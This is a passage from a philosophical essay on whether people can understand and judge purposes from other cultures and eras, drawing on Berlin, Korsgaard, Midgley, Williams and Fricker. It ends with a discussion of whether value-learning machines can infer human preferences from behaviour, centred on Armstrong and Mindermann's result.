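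Engel makes a related point about the kind of objectivity Davidson could have established. The British philosopher Derek Parfit believed that there are facts about what we have reason to do that hold whether or not anything could move us to act on them. On Davidson's account, however, reasons always depend on what someone would believe and want if they were fully rational.

### Berlin's human horizon

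Berlin drew a much weaker conclusion from people's ability to understand each other. In *My Intellectual Path*, an essay he wrote late in life for Chinese readers, he says that human beings can pursue many ultimate values, but not an infinite number. He offers 74, 122 and 26 as possible totals, though the exact number evidently doesn't matter to him. If someone pursues one of these values and we do not, we can still understand why he does, and what it would be like to be drawn to it in his circumstances.

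Berlin called the range of such values the human horizon. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he imagines people who worship trees. If they said the trees were symbols of fertility, or that the grove was sacred to Athena, he would understand them. But if they worshipped trees only because they were made of wood, and could explain no further, he would not know what they meant. These worshippers are in the same position as Anscombe's mud collector, and Berlin places them outside the horizon.

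Berlin does not show that the number of values is finite, and his argument doesn't require it. We might be able to understand an unlimited number of values, just as anyone who knows English can understand an unlimited number of sentences. And even if there were only 26 values, one of them might make sense only to the people who hold it. His argument does require that whatever some human beings value, others can imagine valuing, which is very close to Sartre's claim.

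Berlin used the idea to separate value pluralism from relativism. Value pluralism is the view that there are many genuine ultimate values, which can conflict and cannot all be realised together. Relativism, as he described it, treats values as tastes. One person prefers coffee, another champagne, and there is nothing more to say. Berlin thought that we plainly do learn something about how to live from reading Plato or a novel from medieval Japan, which we could not do if the values of those societies were only tastes or if each civilisation were sealed off from the others.

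Pluralists and relativists also disagree about what people lose when they choose. Suppose a woman in fourteenth-century Surrey must choose between a life of contemplation in a cell and raising a family. For a pluralist, both are really worthwhile, so she loses something either way, and there may be no common scale for comparing the losses. For a relativist, only her parish's standards matter, so if the parish valued only contemplation, she would have no reason to regret not having children.

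### Objective, or only human?

When Berlin called the values within the human horizon "objective", he meant that it is part of human nature to pursue these values and not others, and that what human nature is like is a matter of fact. But this shows only that people do pursue these values, not that they ought to, just as the fact that human beings like sugar does not show that they ought to like it.

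Berlin's own example of Nazism makes the difficulty worse. In *My Intellectual Path*, he says that he finds Nazi values detestable but can understand how someone with enough false beliefs might come to see them as the only salvation. So he can understand a value and still think that nobody should pursue it. He could reply that the Nazi has attached ordinary human values, such as loyalty, to false beliefs about the world. This may be true of the Nazi, but it doesn't explain every detestable thing that people want. A man who enjoys making others afraid of him need not be mistaken about anything, and most of us can understand the attraction.

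Several critics concluded that Berlin had never escaped relativism. In *Relativism* (1961), the political philosopher Leo Strauss complained that Berlin wanted an absolute minimum of private freedom but would not give it an absolute basis. At the end of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin praises people who know that their convictions are only relatively valid but stand by them unflinchingly. In his introduction to *Liberalism and Its Critics* (1984), Michael Sandel asked why anyone should stand unflinchingly by convictions that are only relatively valid.

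A pluralist can answer Sandel by holding that freedom and equality really are good for everyone, but that nothing proves either one always more important when they conflict. The pluralist then has a reason to defend freedom that other people should recognise. Only the priority the pluralist gives freedom over equality is relative. Berlin's position is therefore consistent and different from relativism.

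But the critics are right that there is a gap in Berlin's answer. It depends on freedom being genuinely good, and people's understanding of each other's love of freedom doesn't show that it is. A relativist can read Plato with as much sympathy as Berlin did and then say that Plato's values were right for some Athenians. Berlin has shown that people who can understand one another are not cut off from each other, but not that the values they understand have authority over anyone who doesn't already hold them.

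Berlin also defended universal values in another way. In his conversations with the Iranian philosopher Ramin Jahanbegloo, published in the early 1990s, he described them as values that most people, in most places and at almost all times, have in fact held in common. The survey of sixty societies provides evidence about which values people share, and that evidence does not depend on people understanding one another.

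In the anchoress's case, Berlin's argument establishes less agreement than Davidson's but is more informative about contemplation itself. On Berlin's view, contemplation is something human beings can seek for its own sake, so a modern reader who finds it baffling may not have learned enough about it. That is a good reason to reject Lecky's talk of a delirious brain, but it gives the reader no reason to pray or to think that Christine's time in her cell was well spent.

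### Feeling the force of someone else's reason

Korsgaard's argument would close this gap between seeing why something matters to another person and its mattering to us. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues against the idea that reasons are private. On the private view, your reasons have authority only for you and mine only for me, so I need a further reason to take any notice of yours. Korsgaard thinks reasons are public from the beginning, so I don't need a further reason.

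Korsgaard draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language, one whose words only its speaker could understand. The speaker of such a language could not tell the difference between using a word correctly and merely thinking that he had, so his words would not mean anything. Korsgaard argues that reasons are like meanings, because a consideration that could only ever count for one person would not be a reason.

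Korsgaard's examples are more persuasive than the analogy. If someone calls your name in the street, you can keep walking, but not as you did before, because now you are ignoring someone. You could hear the call as mere noise only if you didn't know the language. In another example, a student and a teacher are trying to arrange a meeting. The student suggests a time when the teacher has to be elsewhere, and the teacher suggests one when the student has a class. Neither treats the other's commitment as a mere fact about what the other is likely to do. They look for a time that suits both, so each allows the other's reasons to count. Korsgaard also thinks that if you are tormenting a stranger who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you can hardly understand the question without feeling some pressure to stop.

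In *Korsgaard's Private-Reasons Argument* (2002), Joshua Gert concluded that neither of the ways Korsgaard uses Wittgenstein shows that one person's reasons must be reasons for everyone. A reason may be public because other people can understand it, or because they have it too. The first doesn't imply the second, just as other people can understand my bank statement without owning the money. Wittgenstein's argument supports, at most, the first kind of publicity.

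In chess, a player can see a reason without having it. If your opponent's bishop threatens your queen, you have a reason to move her. Your opponent understands this as well as you do, since he moved the bishop there to create the threat. But he has no reason to move your queen to safety, and he may hope that you haven't noticed the danger. Korsgaard could reply that he does respect your reasons in a broader way, for example by letting you think for as long as the rules allow. A decent opponent does, but one who bangs the table while you are thinking may understand your position on the board just as well.

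The older Ilongot headhunters, who killed to be rid of their rage, raise a similar problem. If everyone who understood their reason also had it, Rosaldo would have gained a stronger reason to help with a raid each time he understood one better. Korsgaard can reply that the victim has reasons too, and that these rule out the raid. That gives the right answer about raiding, but it still implies that the headhunter's relief gives everyone who understands it some reason in favour of the raid. Some people will accept that, since relief from grief is a good thing. Others will say that they understand exactly what the headhunter hoped for, but that it doesn't count in favour of the raid at all when the means is a stranger's death.

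Gert distinguished between a reason's power to justify an action and its power to require one. Suppose a stranger's child has fallen into a dangerous river. The chance to save the child would justify any passer-by in taking a serious risk, but a passer-by who stayed on the bank because of the danger would not be irrational. On Gert's view, reasons are the same for everyone in what they can justify, but not in what they can require. This seems more believable than Korsgaard's claim, and it explains why her examples are attractive, since someone else's need can always make sense of our helping, even when reason doesn't require us to help.

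Neither philosopher's view implies that the people of Shere had a reason to live in a cell as Christine did. If Korsgaard is right, the neighbours who understood why she wanted silence had a reason not to shout under her window. If Gert is right, her wish to pray could justify a neighbour in spending his evenings carrying her food and water, though he could also reasonably have stayed at home. Both views, like Sartre's separate argument from freedom, treat Christine as someone whose aims count, without implying that contemplation is valuable to anyone else. A neighbour who didn't understand why she wanted to live in the cell would still have known that she needed food.

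## Can a purpose from another age be judged, or taken up again?

A villager in Shere who knew why Christine Carpenter wanted her cell could still wonder whether she was right to enter it, and a devout girl in the next parish might have wondered whether to do the same. Readers who understand Christine nearly seven centuries later can ask both questions. Some people think that outsiders should not judge her. Bernard Williams thought that many outlooks of the distant past are ones nobody today could live by, so there is little point in judging them.

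### A new sword

The Japanese word *tsujigiri*, literally "crossroads-cut", refers to trying out a new sword on a passing stranger. In *Trying Out One's New Sword*, which Kidd's *The Works of Mary Midgley* (2015) traces to *The Listener* of December 1977, Midgley writes that a samurai's sword had to cut through a man from the shoulder to the opposite flank in one stroke. If it failed, the samurai could disgrace himself, offend his ancestors and even let down his emperor. So he tested it on whoever came along the road, unless it was another samurai. His purpose is understandable, since most people know the fear of failing in public with a tool they have never used.

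Midgley, a British philosopher, attacked the view, which she called moral isolationism, that we can never understand another culture well enough to judge it. People usually hold this view because they think it is respectful. She answers that nobody can respect what they cannot understand at all.

Midgley mainly argues that the ban covers more than its supporters want. If we know too little about the samurai to blame them, we also know too little to praise them, because praise is worthless unless we partly understand what we are praising. We could not learn from them, since we could not tell which strangers are worth learning from, and they could not criticise us. Midgley recalls a South American Indian who spent about two weeks in a Brazilian town for an operation that saved his life, and went home with some sharp remarks about how white Brazilians lived. An anthropologist writing in *The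 Guardian* called his remarks a damning indictment of Western civilisation. Midgley thinks they may have been fair, but she asks whether two weeks in old Japan would qualify us to indict the samurai. She thinks understanding comes in degrees, and that outsiders can acquire enough of it to judge, though this usually takes more than two weeks.

An isolationist could accept all this and give up praise as well as blame. But we judge our own way of life partly by comparing it with others, so the isolationist would soon have little basis for judging their own. Most isolationists are also angry with people who despise or mistreat other cultures, and they do not regard that anger as a quirk of their own upbringing.

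Midgley also describes how people tend to defend the samurai against the charge of brutality. They first protest that outsiders may not judge, then explain the ideals of discipline and devotion behind the custom, and may add that the wayfarers accepted the arrangement. They thereby assume that an outsider can understand the custom and ought to judge it more favourably. Their defence also depends on what the listener already values. Discipline will not impress someone who cares nothing for it, and Midgley considers the appeal to the victim's consent a thoroughly modern and Western idea, which would have surprised a samurai very much.

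This is a good argument against isolationism, which depends on our being ignorant of other cultures. It is weaker against a moral relativist who understands the samurai perfectly well and says that he acted rightly by the standards of his time. Midgley replies that if we accept something as a serious moral truth about one culture, we must apply it to others "wherever circumstances admit it". The relativist will deny that such truths exist. Williams granted that they do, but thought that the circumstances of some past societies don't allow us to apply them.

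### Did the samurai's neighbours approve?

Midgley was right to introduce the custom cautiously, with the words "it seems". Some samurai did kill strangers in this way, but the Tokugawa shogunate, which governed Japan from 1603, treated such killings as crimes. In its time, professional testers usually tried new blades on the corpses of executed criminals. Midgley's argument works just as well with an invented custom, so the history matters more to anyone who offers the case as proof that murder at a crossroads was once morally acceptable in Japan.

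The American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objected to that inference in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). As Miranda Fricker explains in *Styles of Moral Relativism*, Moody-Adams argued that the whole culture could have approved of the practice only if travellers in danger would generally have agreed to die for it. Fricker thinks consent is not quite the right test, because people can refuse to undergo something they believe is right. A thief may support prisons and still not want to go to one. But the traveller, the people who loved him and everyone else who used that road had obvious grounds for thinking the practice wrong. Fricker quotes the philosopher Neil Levy, who says that a relativist who calls the killing permissible in medieval Japan lets the samurai dictate "what counts as morality for everyone". Few people would make the same mistake about the Sicilian Mafia and suppose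 that shopkeepers who pay it protection money belong to a moral culture in which extortion is right.

Moody-Adams concluded that even traditional societies leave some room for criticism, and that moral inquiry across cultures and epochs depends on this. An outsider who condemns the samurai for killing a traveller may only be repeating a criticism the traveller's widow made at the time.

The argument helps less if nobody objected. Fricker admits the samurai might have been powerful enough to keep others from even thinking of the killings as murder, though she doubts they were. Slavery in ancient Greece is a harder case. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Williams argued that most free Greeks thought of slavery as necessary to their way of life, and as terrible luck for the slaves, without asking whether it was just. Aristotle does mention people who considered slavery contrary to nature, so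 at least some Greeks had asked, but nobody recorded what most of the slaves thought.

### Understanding and excusing

Understanding a purpose leaves open whether the act was wrong and, if it was, whether the person is to blame. Contrary to the French proverb that to understand everything is to forgive everything, understanding often makes people less forgiving. Someone who saw Anscombe's Nazi setting up his mortar might suppose that he was aiming at soldiers, and would judge him far more harshly after learning his real purpose.

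Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, shows how we can judge an act bad without blaming the person who did it. She imagines a schoolmaster of a few decades ago who regularly caned boys. He took no pleasure in it and did not deceive himself. Like nearly everyone around him, he believed it was a proper part of discipline. Fricker judges that he assaulted children and that what he did was bad, but she does not blame him, because he had no way to see it as assault within the routine moral thinking of his time. A colleague who saw that caning was brutal but carried on would be blameworthy.

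Fricker adds a milder criticism for people who live while opinion is changing. If the schoolmaster was still caning boys complacently when many others had begun to call it cruel, we may be disappointed in him for a failure of moral imagination. She calls this moral-epistemic disappointment, and says he might feel it about himself after he retires. She accepts that there is no exact point at which a new moral idea becomes available to someone. One boy shouting that the master has no right to beat him might not be enough to make the idea available to the master.

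Fricker's distinction between historical and personal causes of ignorance is a weak point in her account. She holds that a present-day teacher who was beaten as a child, and grew up thinking it normal, is still blameworthy, though she allows that this may be tragic. It is hard to see why he deserves more blame than the earlier schoolmaster, since neither chose the upbringing that misled him. Fricker might reply that the present-day teacher need only listen to his colleagues, who could correct him. That is a fair reason to blame him more if he has such colleagues and some reason to trust them.

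On this account, we can blame Henry VIII for having Anne Boleyn executed, because plenty of people in Tudor England could have told him what was wrong with killing a wife who had disappointed him. Whether we can blame a samurai depends on when he lived and whom he had listened to, though under the Tokugawa he could have learned from the law that his act was wrong.

### Lives that nobody can live

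Judging a samurai is different from becoming one. Williams called a group's confrontation with another outlook real if that outlook is a real option for the group, meaning that its members could actually come to live by it, and notional if it is not. As Fricker sets out his conditions, they must be able to live inside the outlook in their own historical circumstances without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale, and to make sense, looking back, of their decision to adopt it. Williams allowed that this is a matter of degree. His examples of outlooks that fail are those of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai, of which he wrote that "there is no way of living them".

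The obstacle is partly social. A samurai needed a lord to serve, peasants to feed him and neighbours who recognised him as a samurai. A man in Osaka today can buy a sword, train with it every morning and study the old codes of honour, but nobody now fills those roles. Fricker compares such experiments to reality television. Plenty Coups met the same obstacle within his lifetime, when the Crow moved to a reservation and there was no longer any way to plant a coup-stick.

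The other obstacle is what people can believe. Christine is a useful comparison because her outlook is a real option for some people and not for others. Since 1983, Catholic canon law has recognised hermits who make their vows to the local bishop, so a devout Catholic woman in Surrey could live a life fairly close to Christine's, though fewer of her neighbours would see the point of it. An atheist might envy the silence, but she could not seek union with God in it unless she came to believe in him, or pretended to herself that she did.

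Sartre need not disagree with Williams, since people can rediscover a distant purpose in thought without living by it. Sartre's more demanding claim, that whoever chooses a way of life chooses it for everyone, concerns "the entire epoch in which we find ourselves", so it presumably does not extend to people of other epochs. Sartre can therefore agree that nobody today could live as a samurai. Williams has shown that not every human purpose remains open to everyone, contrary to what someone might take Sartre's lecture to mean.

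### Kant at the court of King Arthur

Williams went further, and his view conflicts with Midgley's. He held that calling an outlook good or bad, right or wrong, no longer has a point when that outlook is not a real option for us, a view he called the relativism of distance. On Fricker's reading, his reason was that moral appraisal exists mainly to help people decide how to live and what to do about one another. We will never have to decide whether to live as Bronze Age chiefs, or what to do about them.

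Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, contrasts the relativism of distance with ordinary relativism, the view that each society's values are right for that society. The former endorses nobody's values and only identifies "certain judgements which they need not make", where "they" are people like us. Thomas Nagel held that anyone who reads about a caste society has to ask whether its hereditary inequalities are justified. Williams agrees if the society exists now, but if it disappeared long ago, he doubts that reason obliges us to ask. He could not see what difference it makes to anyone's ethical thought to imagine Kant at the court of King Arthur, disapproving of its injustices.

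He also asked Nagel a harder question: if liberal principles are correct for all times, why did nearly everyone in the past fail to see it? We can explain why people once got chemistry wrong. Those who believe in timeless moral truths owe a similar explanation, and Williams thought they had none. But they have a partial one, because people who benefit from a hierarchy have strong motives not to examine it and often have the power to silence those who would. This may explain many defences of slavery and caste, but it does not explain every past belief that liberals reject, since people held some of those beliefs against their own interests.

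Williams still allowed historians to make some judgments. He thought it obvious that Caligula was a singularly nasty man and that Cicero was self-important. He also thought that people in any age can tell a government from a gang of brigands, because the power to coerce others never by itself makes coercion legitimate.

Justice was Williams's main exception to the relativism of distance, and *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* gives several reasons for it. We can call a whole society unjust without asking whether anybody in it was to blame. Past societies had their own ideas of justice, and ours descend from them. We can also ask whether people accepted a hierarchy only because those at the top had the power to make them accept it. If so, their acceptance does little to justify it. Still, he wrote only that considerations of justice "may" go beyond the relativism of distance.

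Fricker thinks once Williams has made this exception, he must make many more. Our ideas of cruelty and courage also descend from older ones, so it is unclear why we may call the samurai's society unjust but not the samurai cruel. Williams himself pointed out that people who have no custom of human sacrifice can recognise one elsewhere as the deliberate killing of a captive, and be horrified by it without misunderstanding anything. He was writing about societies that meet each other, but the description fits an ancient sacrifice just as well.

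Fricker also argues that the test of a real option draws the line in the wrong place. Williams meant it to exclude the lives of samurai and Bronze Age chiefs but not those of people in the recent past. Yet hardly anyone in Britain today could live as the Victorians did, denying women the vote in good conscience and feeling shame at the sight of an ankle. By his test, we should stop judging the Victorians too. Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, defends Williams with a new interpretation of what he meant by an "outlook", and thinks Fricker's criticisms can be answered. One could reply that Williams had in mind whole systems of belief, and that modern Britons still share most of the Victorian system. But the test then depends on how many beliefs are shared, and nobody has said how many are enough.

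Her most basic objection is that whether we may judge an outlook doesn't depend on whether we could convert to it. I think she is right, and Midgley's essay helps to explain why. When we judge something, Midgley says, we take it as an example to aim at or avoid. A single trait can be such an example even if we could not adopt the whole way of life. A surgeon who reads about the samurai may resolve to practise as patiently as they did, and also notice with some discomfort how easily pride in a skill can lead people to treat others as material. Someone who accepts Berlin's pluralism can say that the samurai's discipline was a genuine good and their killing a great wrong.

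Williams's more modest claim, that we need not judge the whole of history, still holds. A historian of Bronze Age trade can write a good book without deciding whether the chiefs were wicked. But Williams also said that such judgements are *inappropriate*, and he has given no good reason for that.

### The living and the dead

Williams never applied his relativism to living cultures. He thought that in the modern world every confrontation between cultures is real. Ordinary relativism, he says, is always too early or too late. It is too early before two peoples meet, because neither has any occasion to judge the other. It is too late once they have met, because they have to deal with each other, so there is "a new 'we' to be negotiated".

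Fricker replies that many living outlooks are not real options for people elsewhere. A group of Western liberals at home could no more adopt the outlook of a Yemeni village than that of a samurai. This is surely true, and it shows that Williams confused being able to live by an outlook with having to respond to the people who hold it. Western governments have to decide whether to trade with Yemen and whom to accept as refugees, and Yemenis have to decide what to make of Western governments, whether or not either could live as the other does. This need to respond is a good reason to judge the outlooks of living people, but it does not apply to any of the dead, including the Victorians. It therefore cannot support the distinction Williams wanted to draw between different parts of the past.

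Distance in time also differs from distance in space because the dead cannot correct our judgements of them. Midgley's traveller could tell the Brazilians what he thought of them, and they could tell him what he had misunderstood. We cannot have that exchange with the samurai or the man he killed, so we have more reason to doubt our judgements of them. But a mistaken judgement cannot harm the dead, whereas one about a living people may lead to sanctions or war. This may be partly why Williams warned against calling every illiberal practice abroad a violation of human rights. He wanted critics to find out first how much coercion there was, whether opponents could speak, and whether people accepted the system only because of the power it served.

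Williams treated future people as a special case, because we cannot know their outlook but can affect it. He argued that we should leave remote generations the means to live and the habit of free inquiry, and let them work out the rest, rather than try to make them hold our values.

Not everyone can live by every human purpose. Nobody can be a samurai now, and a woman cannot be an anchoress while she is an atheist. We can still judge any purpose we understand well enough, though we should not blame people who had no way of knowing better. But judging takes more than Sartre's claim provides, because even with enough information to understand what a samurai was after, we also need to know what a stranger's life is worth. In practice, Sartre's universality is limited to understanding. A modern reader can understand Christine without taking a vow or deciding whether she should have taken hers.

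## Can a machine work out purposes from behaviour alone?

A modern reader who tries to understand Christine has been hungry, lonely and afraid of dying, and has given up some things for the sake of others. A machine starts only with what its designers and its data supply. Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer people's values from evidence, instead of being given a list of them. Sartre's claim was about human beings, but it depended on information, and a machine could record far more of what a person does than any neighbour or historian. If a complete record of someone's behaviour were enough to reveal their purposes, such a machine should be able to find them.

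Lists of values tend to leave things out. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) imagine a household robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner. Its designers had told it about meals but not about what the pet meant to the family.

### Learning from journeys

Most work on value learning from behaviour uses inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer goals from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much an agent values it, and the program learns by trial and error to score highly. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but a reward function for scrambling an egg is much harder to write. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, therefore proposed in 1998 that a program should watch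 people and look for the reward function that would explain what they do. He and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for this in 2000.

In a simple version, the program describes each route a driver could take by its length, traffic and hills, and gives each of these a weight. It predicts which routes a driver with those weights would take and compares them with the routes drivers actually took. If the real drivers climbed fewer hills than it predicted, it lowers the weight on hills and tries again. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, which used 110 million trips from Google Maps and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

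The method assumes that drivers mostly take the routes they prefer. That is reasonable for drivers, but less obviously so for someone like Christine.

### Nine days out of ten

Suppose a woman fasts on nine days out of ten. A common formula for people who choose imperfectly gives the chance that she fasts on any day as

1/(1 + exp(−*βd*)).

Here *d* is how much more she values fasting than eating, and *β* is how reliably she acts on her values. If *β* is zero, she is equally likely to fast or eat. If it is large, she nearly always chooses what she values more, and if it is negative, she tends to choose what she values less.

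Since she fasts with a chance of 0.9, exp(−*βd*) must be 1/9, so *βd* = ln 9, or about 2.2. Many pairs of numbers have that product:

| *β* | *d* | What the numbers mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | She values fasting more and acts on her values fairly reliably |
| 2 | 1.1 | She values fasting by half as much, but acts on her values more reliably |
| −1 | −2.2 | She values eating more, but usually does the opposite of what she values |

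Watching her for another ten years would give a more precise figure than 0.9, but it would not separate *β* from *d*. A machine could predict her meals as well as anyone can and still be unable to tell whether bringing her breakfast would help her.

### Any values can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They treat a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. They then suppose that the machine has a complete description of what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

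Their first result is that even this machine cannot find a unique planner and reward function. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. Someone could therefore claim that Christine cared only about herring and had a planner that would have sent her into a cell whatever she cared about. A perfectly rational agent with one set of values also behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational agent with the opposite set. Whatever the machine does on the person's behalf, it cannot rule out a reward function under which its shortfall from the best result is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

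When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this preference does not single out the right explanation of a person's behaviour. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that can write it out. By this measure, some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that the person values nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that the only thing she values is doing exactly what she does at each moment. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate her behaviour, and these two contain hardly anything else, so no other explanation can be much shorter.

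A sensible explanation of her behaviour also has an opposite of almost the same length, which puts a minus sign in front of her reward function and has the planner reverse the sign again. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same.

These opposites are harder to argue against than the absurd explanations. The shortest program that generates the woman's behaviour might be one that encodes her real values and biases. The sensible explanation would then be slightly shorter than the absurd ones, which have to contain that program and a little more. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is unlikely, because a sensible explanation must specify exactly how biased she is. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of these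 people's values would have to specify how much of each price was due to the bias. This is a good reason to expect a long explanation, but it does not show that a shorter one would generate the same behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim only as a conjecture.

The result about opposites does not need the conjecture. Any theory in physics also has a version with two extra minus signs that cancel out, but both versions make the same predictions, which is all that most physicists want from them. A machine, however, would use the woman's reward function to decide what to do for her, so a wrong sign would lead it to work against her.

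### Charity towards the woman who fasts

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational, which nobody can deduce from observation alone. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that one cannot infer what ought to be from what is. They think people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what a neighbour wants and when she is being foolish. In the fasting example, assuming that *β* is positive is enough to rule out the possibility that the woman secretly values eating.

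Davidson's principle of charity similarly counts against reading a woman as acting against her own values nine days out of ten, since such a person is hardly coherent. Armstrong and Mindermann do not mention Davidson. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, an essay defending their result, instead compares it with the work of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we predict what people do by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires.

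Davidson would have denied that the perverse woman is a real possibility, since no charitable interpreter could discover her hidden wish to eat. The essay instead treats a person's preferences as an interpretation we choose rather than a fact about the world. People find some interpretations natural because they use their own minds as a model of other people's. According to the essay, a machine without this ability could conclude that people are fully rational and not be wrong, even if it had all the world's video feeds and could perfectly predict what people will do.

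A reader objected that he really does prefer a happy life to one of agony, however many ways there are to model him. He compared preferences to temperature, which is a fact about the world even though we choose the scale. He has a point, since Anders Celsius's first scale measured temperature even though it ran backwards, with water boiling at 0 degrees and freezing at 100. But someone who did not know that it ran backwards might have mistaken cold for heat. Similarly, even if there is a fact about what the woman wants, the machine cannot work out from her behaviour whether her planner works towards what she wants or against it.

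### A chapel and a broken bridge

Economists have faced a related problem since the 1980s, when they began to infer people's preferences from series of choices. They found that behaviour may not reveal a person's reward function even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose a man walks to a chapel every morning, prays there and goes home. Here are two reward functions that would explain this:

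| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walking to the chapel | −1 | 9 |
| Praying there | 10 | 0 |
| Leaving without praying | 0 | −10 |

Under either reward function, walking to the chapel and praying is worth 9 in total, walking there and leaving at once is worth −1, and staying at home is worth 0, so a rational man would go and pray. But under the first he dislikes the walk and wants to pray, while under the second he likes the walk and gets nothing from the prayer. The second function adds 10 to the reward for getting to the chapel and subtracts 10 from the reward for praying or leaving. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that any method of inferring rewards from expert behaviour alone faces this kind of ambiguity.

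Suppose a bridge on the way collapses, so that anyone who sets out has to turn back. The man with the first reward function stays at home, while the man with the second still sets out every morning because he values the walk itself. A change of circumstances can therefore reveal a difference that would not show in years of ordinary mornings. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof that watching a rational person in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover the reward function, apart from a constant added to every value.

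Researchers who cannot change a person's circumstances have to assume something about the person's values. In a 2026 study of people who read serialised fiction, Peter Lee and his colleagues assumed that giving up on a story was worth nothing to the reader, so that they could estimate what each further chapter was worth. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong assumption of this kind may fit the observed behaviour perfectly but fail to predict what people do when circumstances change. They also discuss recent work showing that some predictions are reliable even when the reward function is uncertain.

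Other theorists have extended these results to harder cases. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) deals with people whose choices affect one another, where the same ambiguity arises. It uses varied environments and aims for less than the exact reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that this person's choices become nearly as good as possible on average, we can learn which kind of film they like best, but there is no general way to learn how much they like the others. We can learn more if their choices come to follow the formula from the fasting example and we know *β*. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues define *β* as zero or greater, so their model excludes the woman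 who does the opposite of what she values.

None of this recent theory overturns the 2018 result, because it mostly assumes something about how people choose and then asks what we can learn about their values. If a bridge is broken, we can learn from what a man does next whether he wants to pray or likes to set out. But we can't tell a woman who values fasting from a perverse woman who values eating, because the perverse woman would do the opposite of what she valued in every new situation. Rawat and Rust add that there has been relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational.

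### Values missing from the list

A second limit would remain even if everyone were perfectly rational. A learning program searches a set of candidate reward functions, and it cannot find a value that none of them contains. Designers often keep the set small to reduce ambiguity, but a smaller set is more likely to omit the right one.

Suppose the designers describe an anchoress's day in terms of food, warmth, noise and company. No combination of weights on these amounts to wanting to know God. Suppose also that the program has only two candidates. In one she dislikes company and turns away 80 per cent of her visitors, and in the other she does not mind it and turns away half. In fact she turns away 80 visitors out of 100 because she wants to pray. If the program begins by treating the candidates as equally likely, the evidence favours the first by

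(0.8/0.5)⁸⁰ × (0.2/0.5)²⁰,

which is more than 200 million to one. Further observation would only make the program more certain that she dislikes company. A machine that acted on this might move her to a comfortable hut miles from the nearest church. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work for the same danger, that a machine with the wrong model of human rewards can make disastrous decisions with great confidence.

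Newer methods use neural networks that find the relevant features themselves, so designers no longer have to list them by hand. But a program can still reward only differences that appear in its data. A camera in the cell would record a woman on her knees, but the recording might not show whether she was praying or daydreaming.

People can have the same difficulty, as Rosaldo did while his idea of grief left out rage, but they can revise their ideas. A program with a fixed set of candidate purposes cannot do that itself, but its designers can enlarge the set once they realise what is missing.

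### Coins, cards and mammals

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that a machine could learn people's biases from data. In 2025, Axel Anderson and his colleagues did something like this with professional tennis players. They assumed that the players wanted to win, and used the directions of their serves to infer the players' sometimes mistaken beliefs about which serves would work.

We could try the same with the woman who fasts. Suppose we repeatedly offer her two boxes, one of which visibly holds one more coin than the other, and she takes the fuller box 73 per cent of the time. If a coin is worth 1 to her, the formula gives *β* = 1. If she is as reliable about fasting as she is about coins, she values a day's fast about 2.2 coins more than a day's eating. This rules out the perverse woman only if we assume that she wants the coins. If we assumed that she wanted to be rid of them,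 the same choices would give *β* = −1. Most people do want coins, so the first assumption is usually safe, but it may not be for someone who has taken a vow of poverty.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that it may help to look at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as though his is even stronger, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to please him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. These opposite aims lead to the same action. If we could see the steps in Alice's reasoning, we could tell whether she had been thinking about the cards or Bob's manner. But for a real person, we would first have to know which events in the brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

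Sarma and Hay ask what a machine should assume before it has observed anyone. They think it has to begin with a rough guess about human values, and that a better guess would let it learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes. They propose basing the guess on motives humans share with other mammals, such as attachment, anger, playfulness and distress at loss. In their view, human values come from these motives, human intelligence and thousands of years of social and cultural history. A machine that started with the motives might learn much of the rest from books, films and news.

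This starting point might have helped Rosaldo, since it includes both loss and anger. It helps less with the woman who fasts. Hungry mammals eat, so a machine that began with mammalian motives would expect her to value food, which would make the perverse reading *more* likely. To avoid that conclusion, the machine would also have to assume strongly that people seldom act against their own values. Both assumptions are reasonable for most people, but they conflict when the person is an ascetic.

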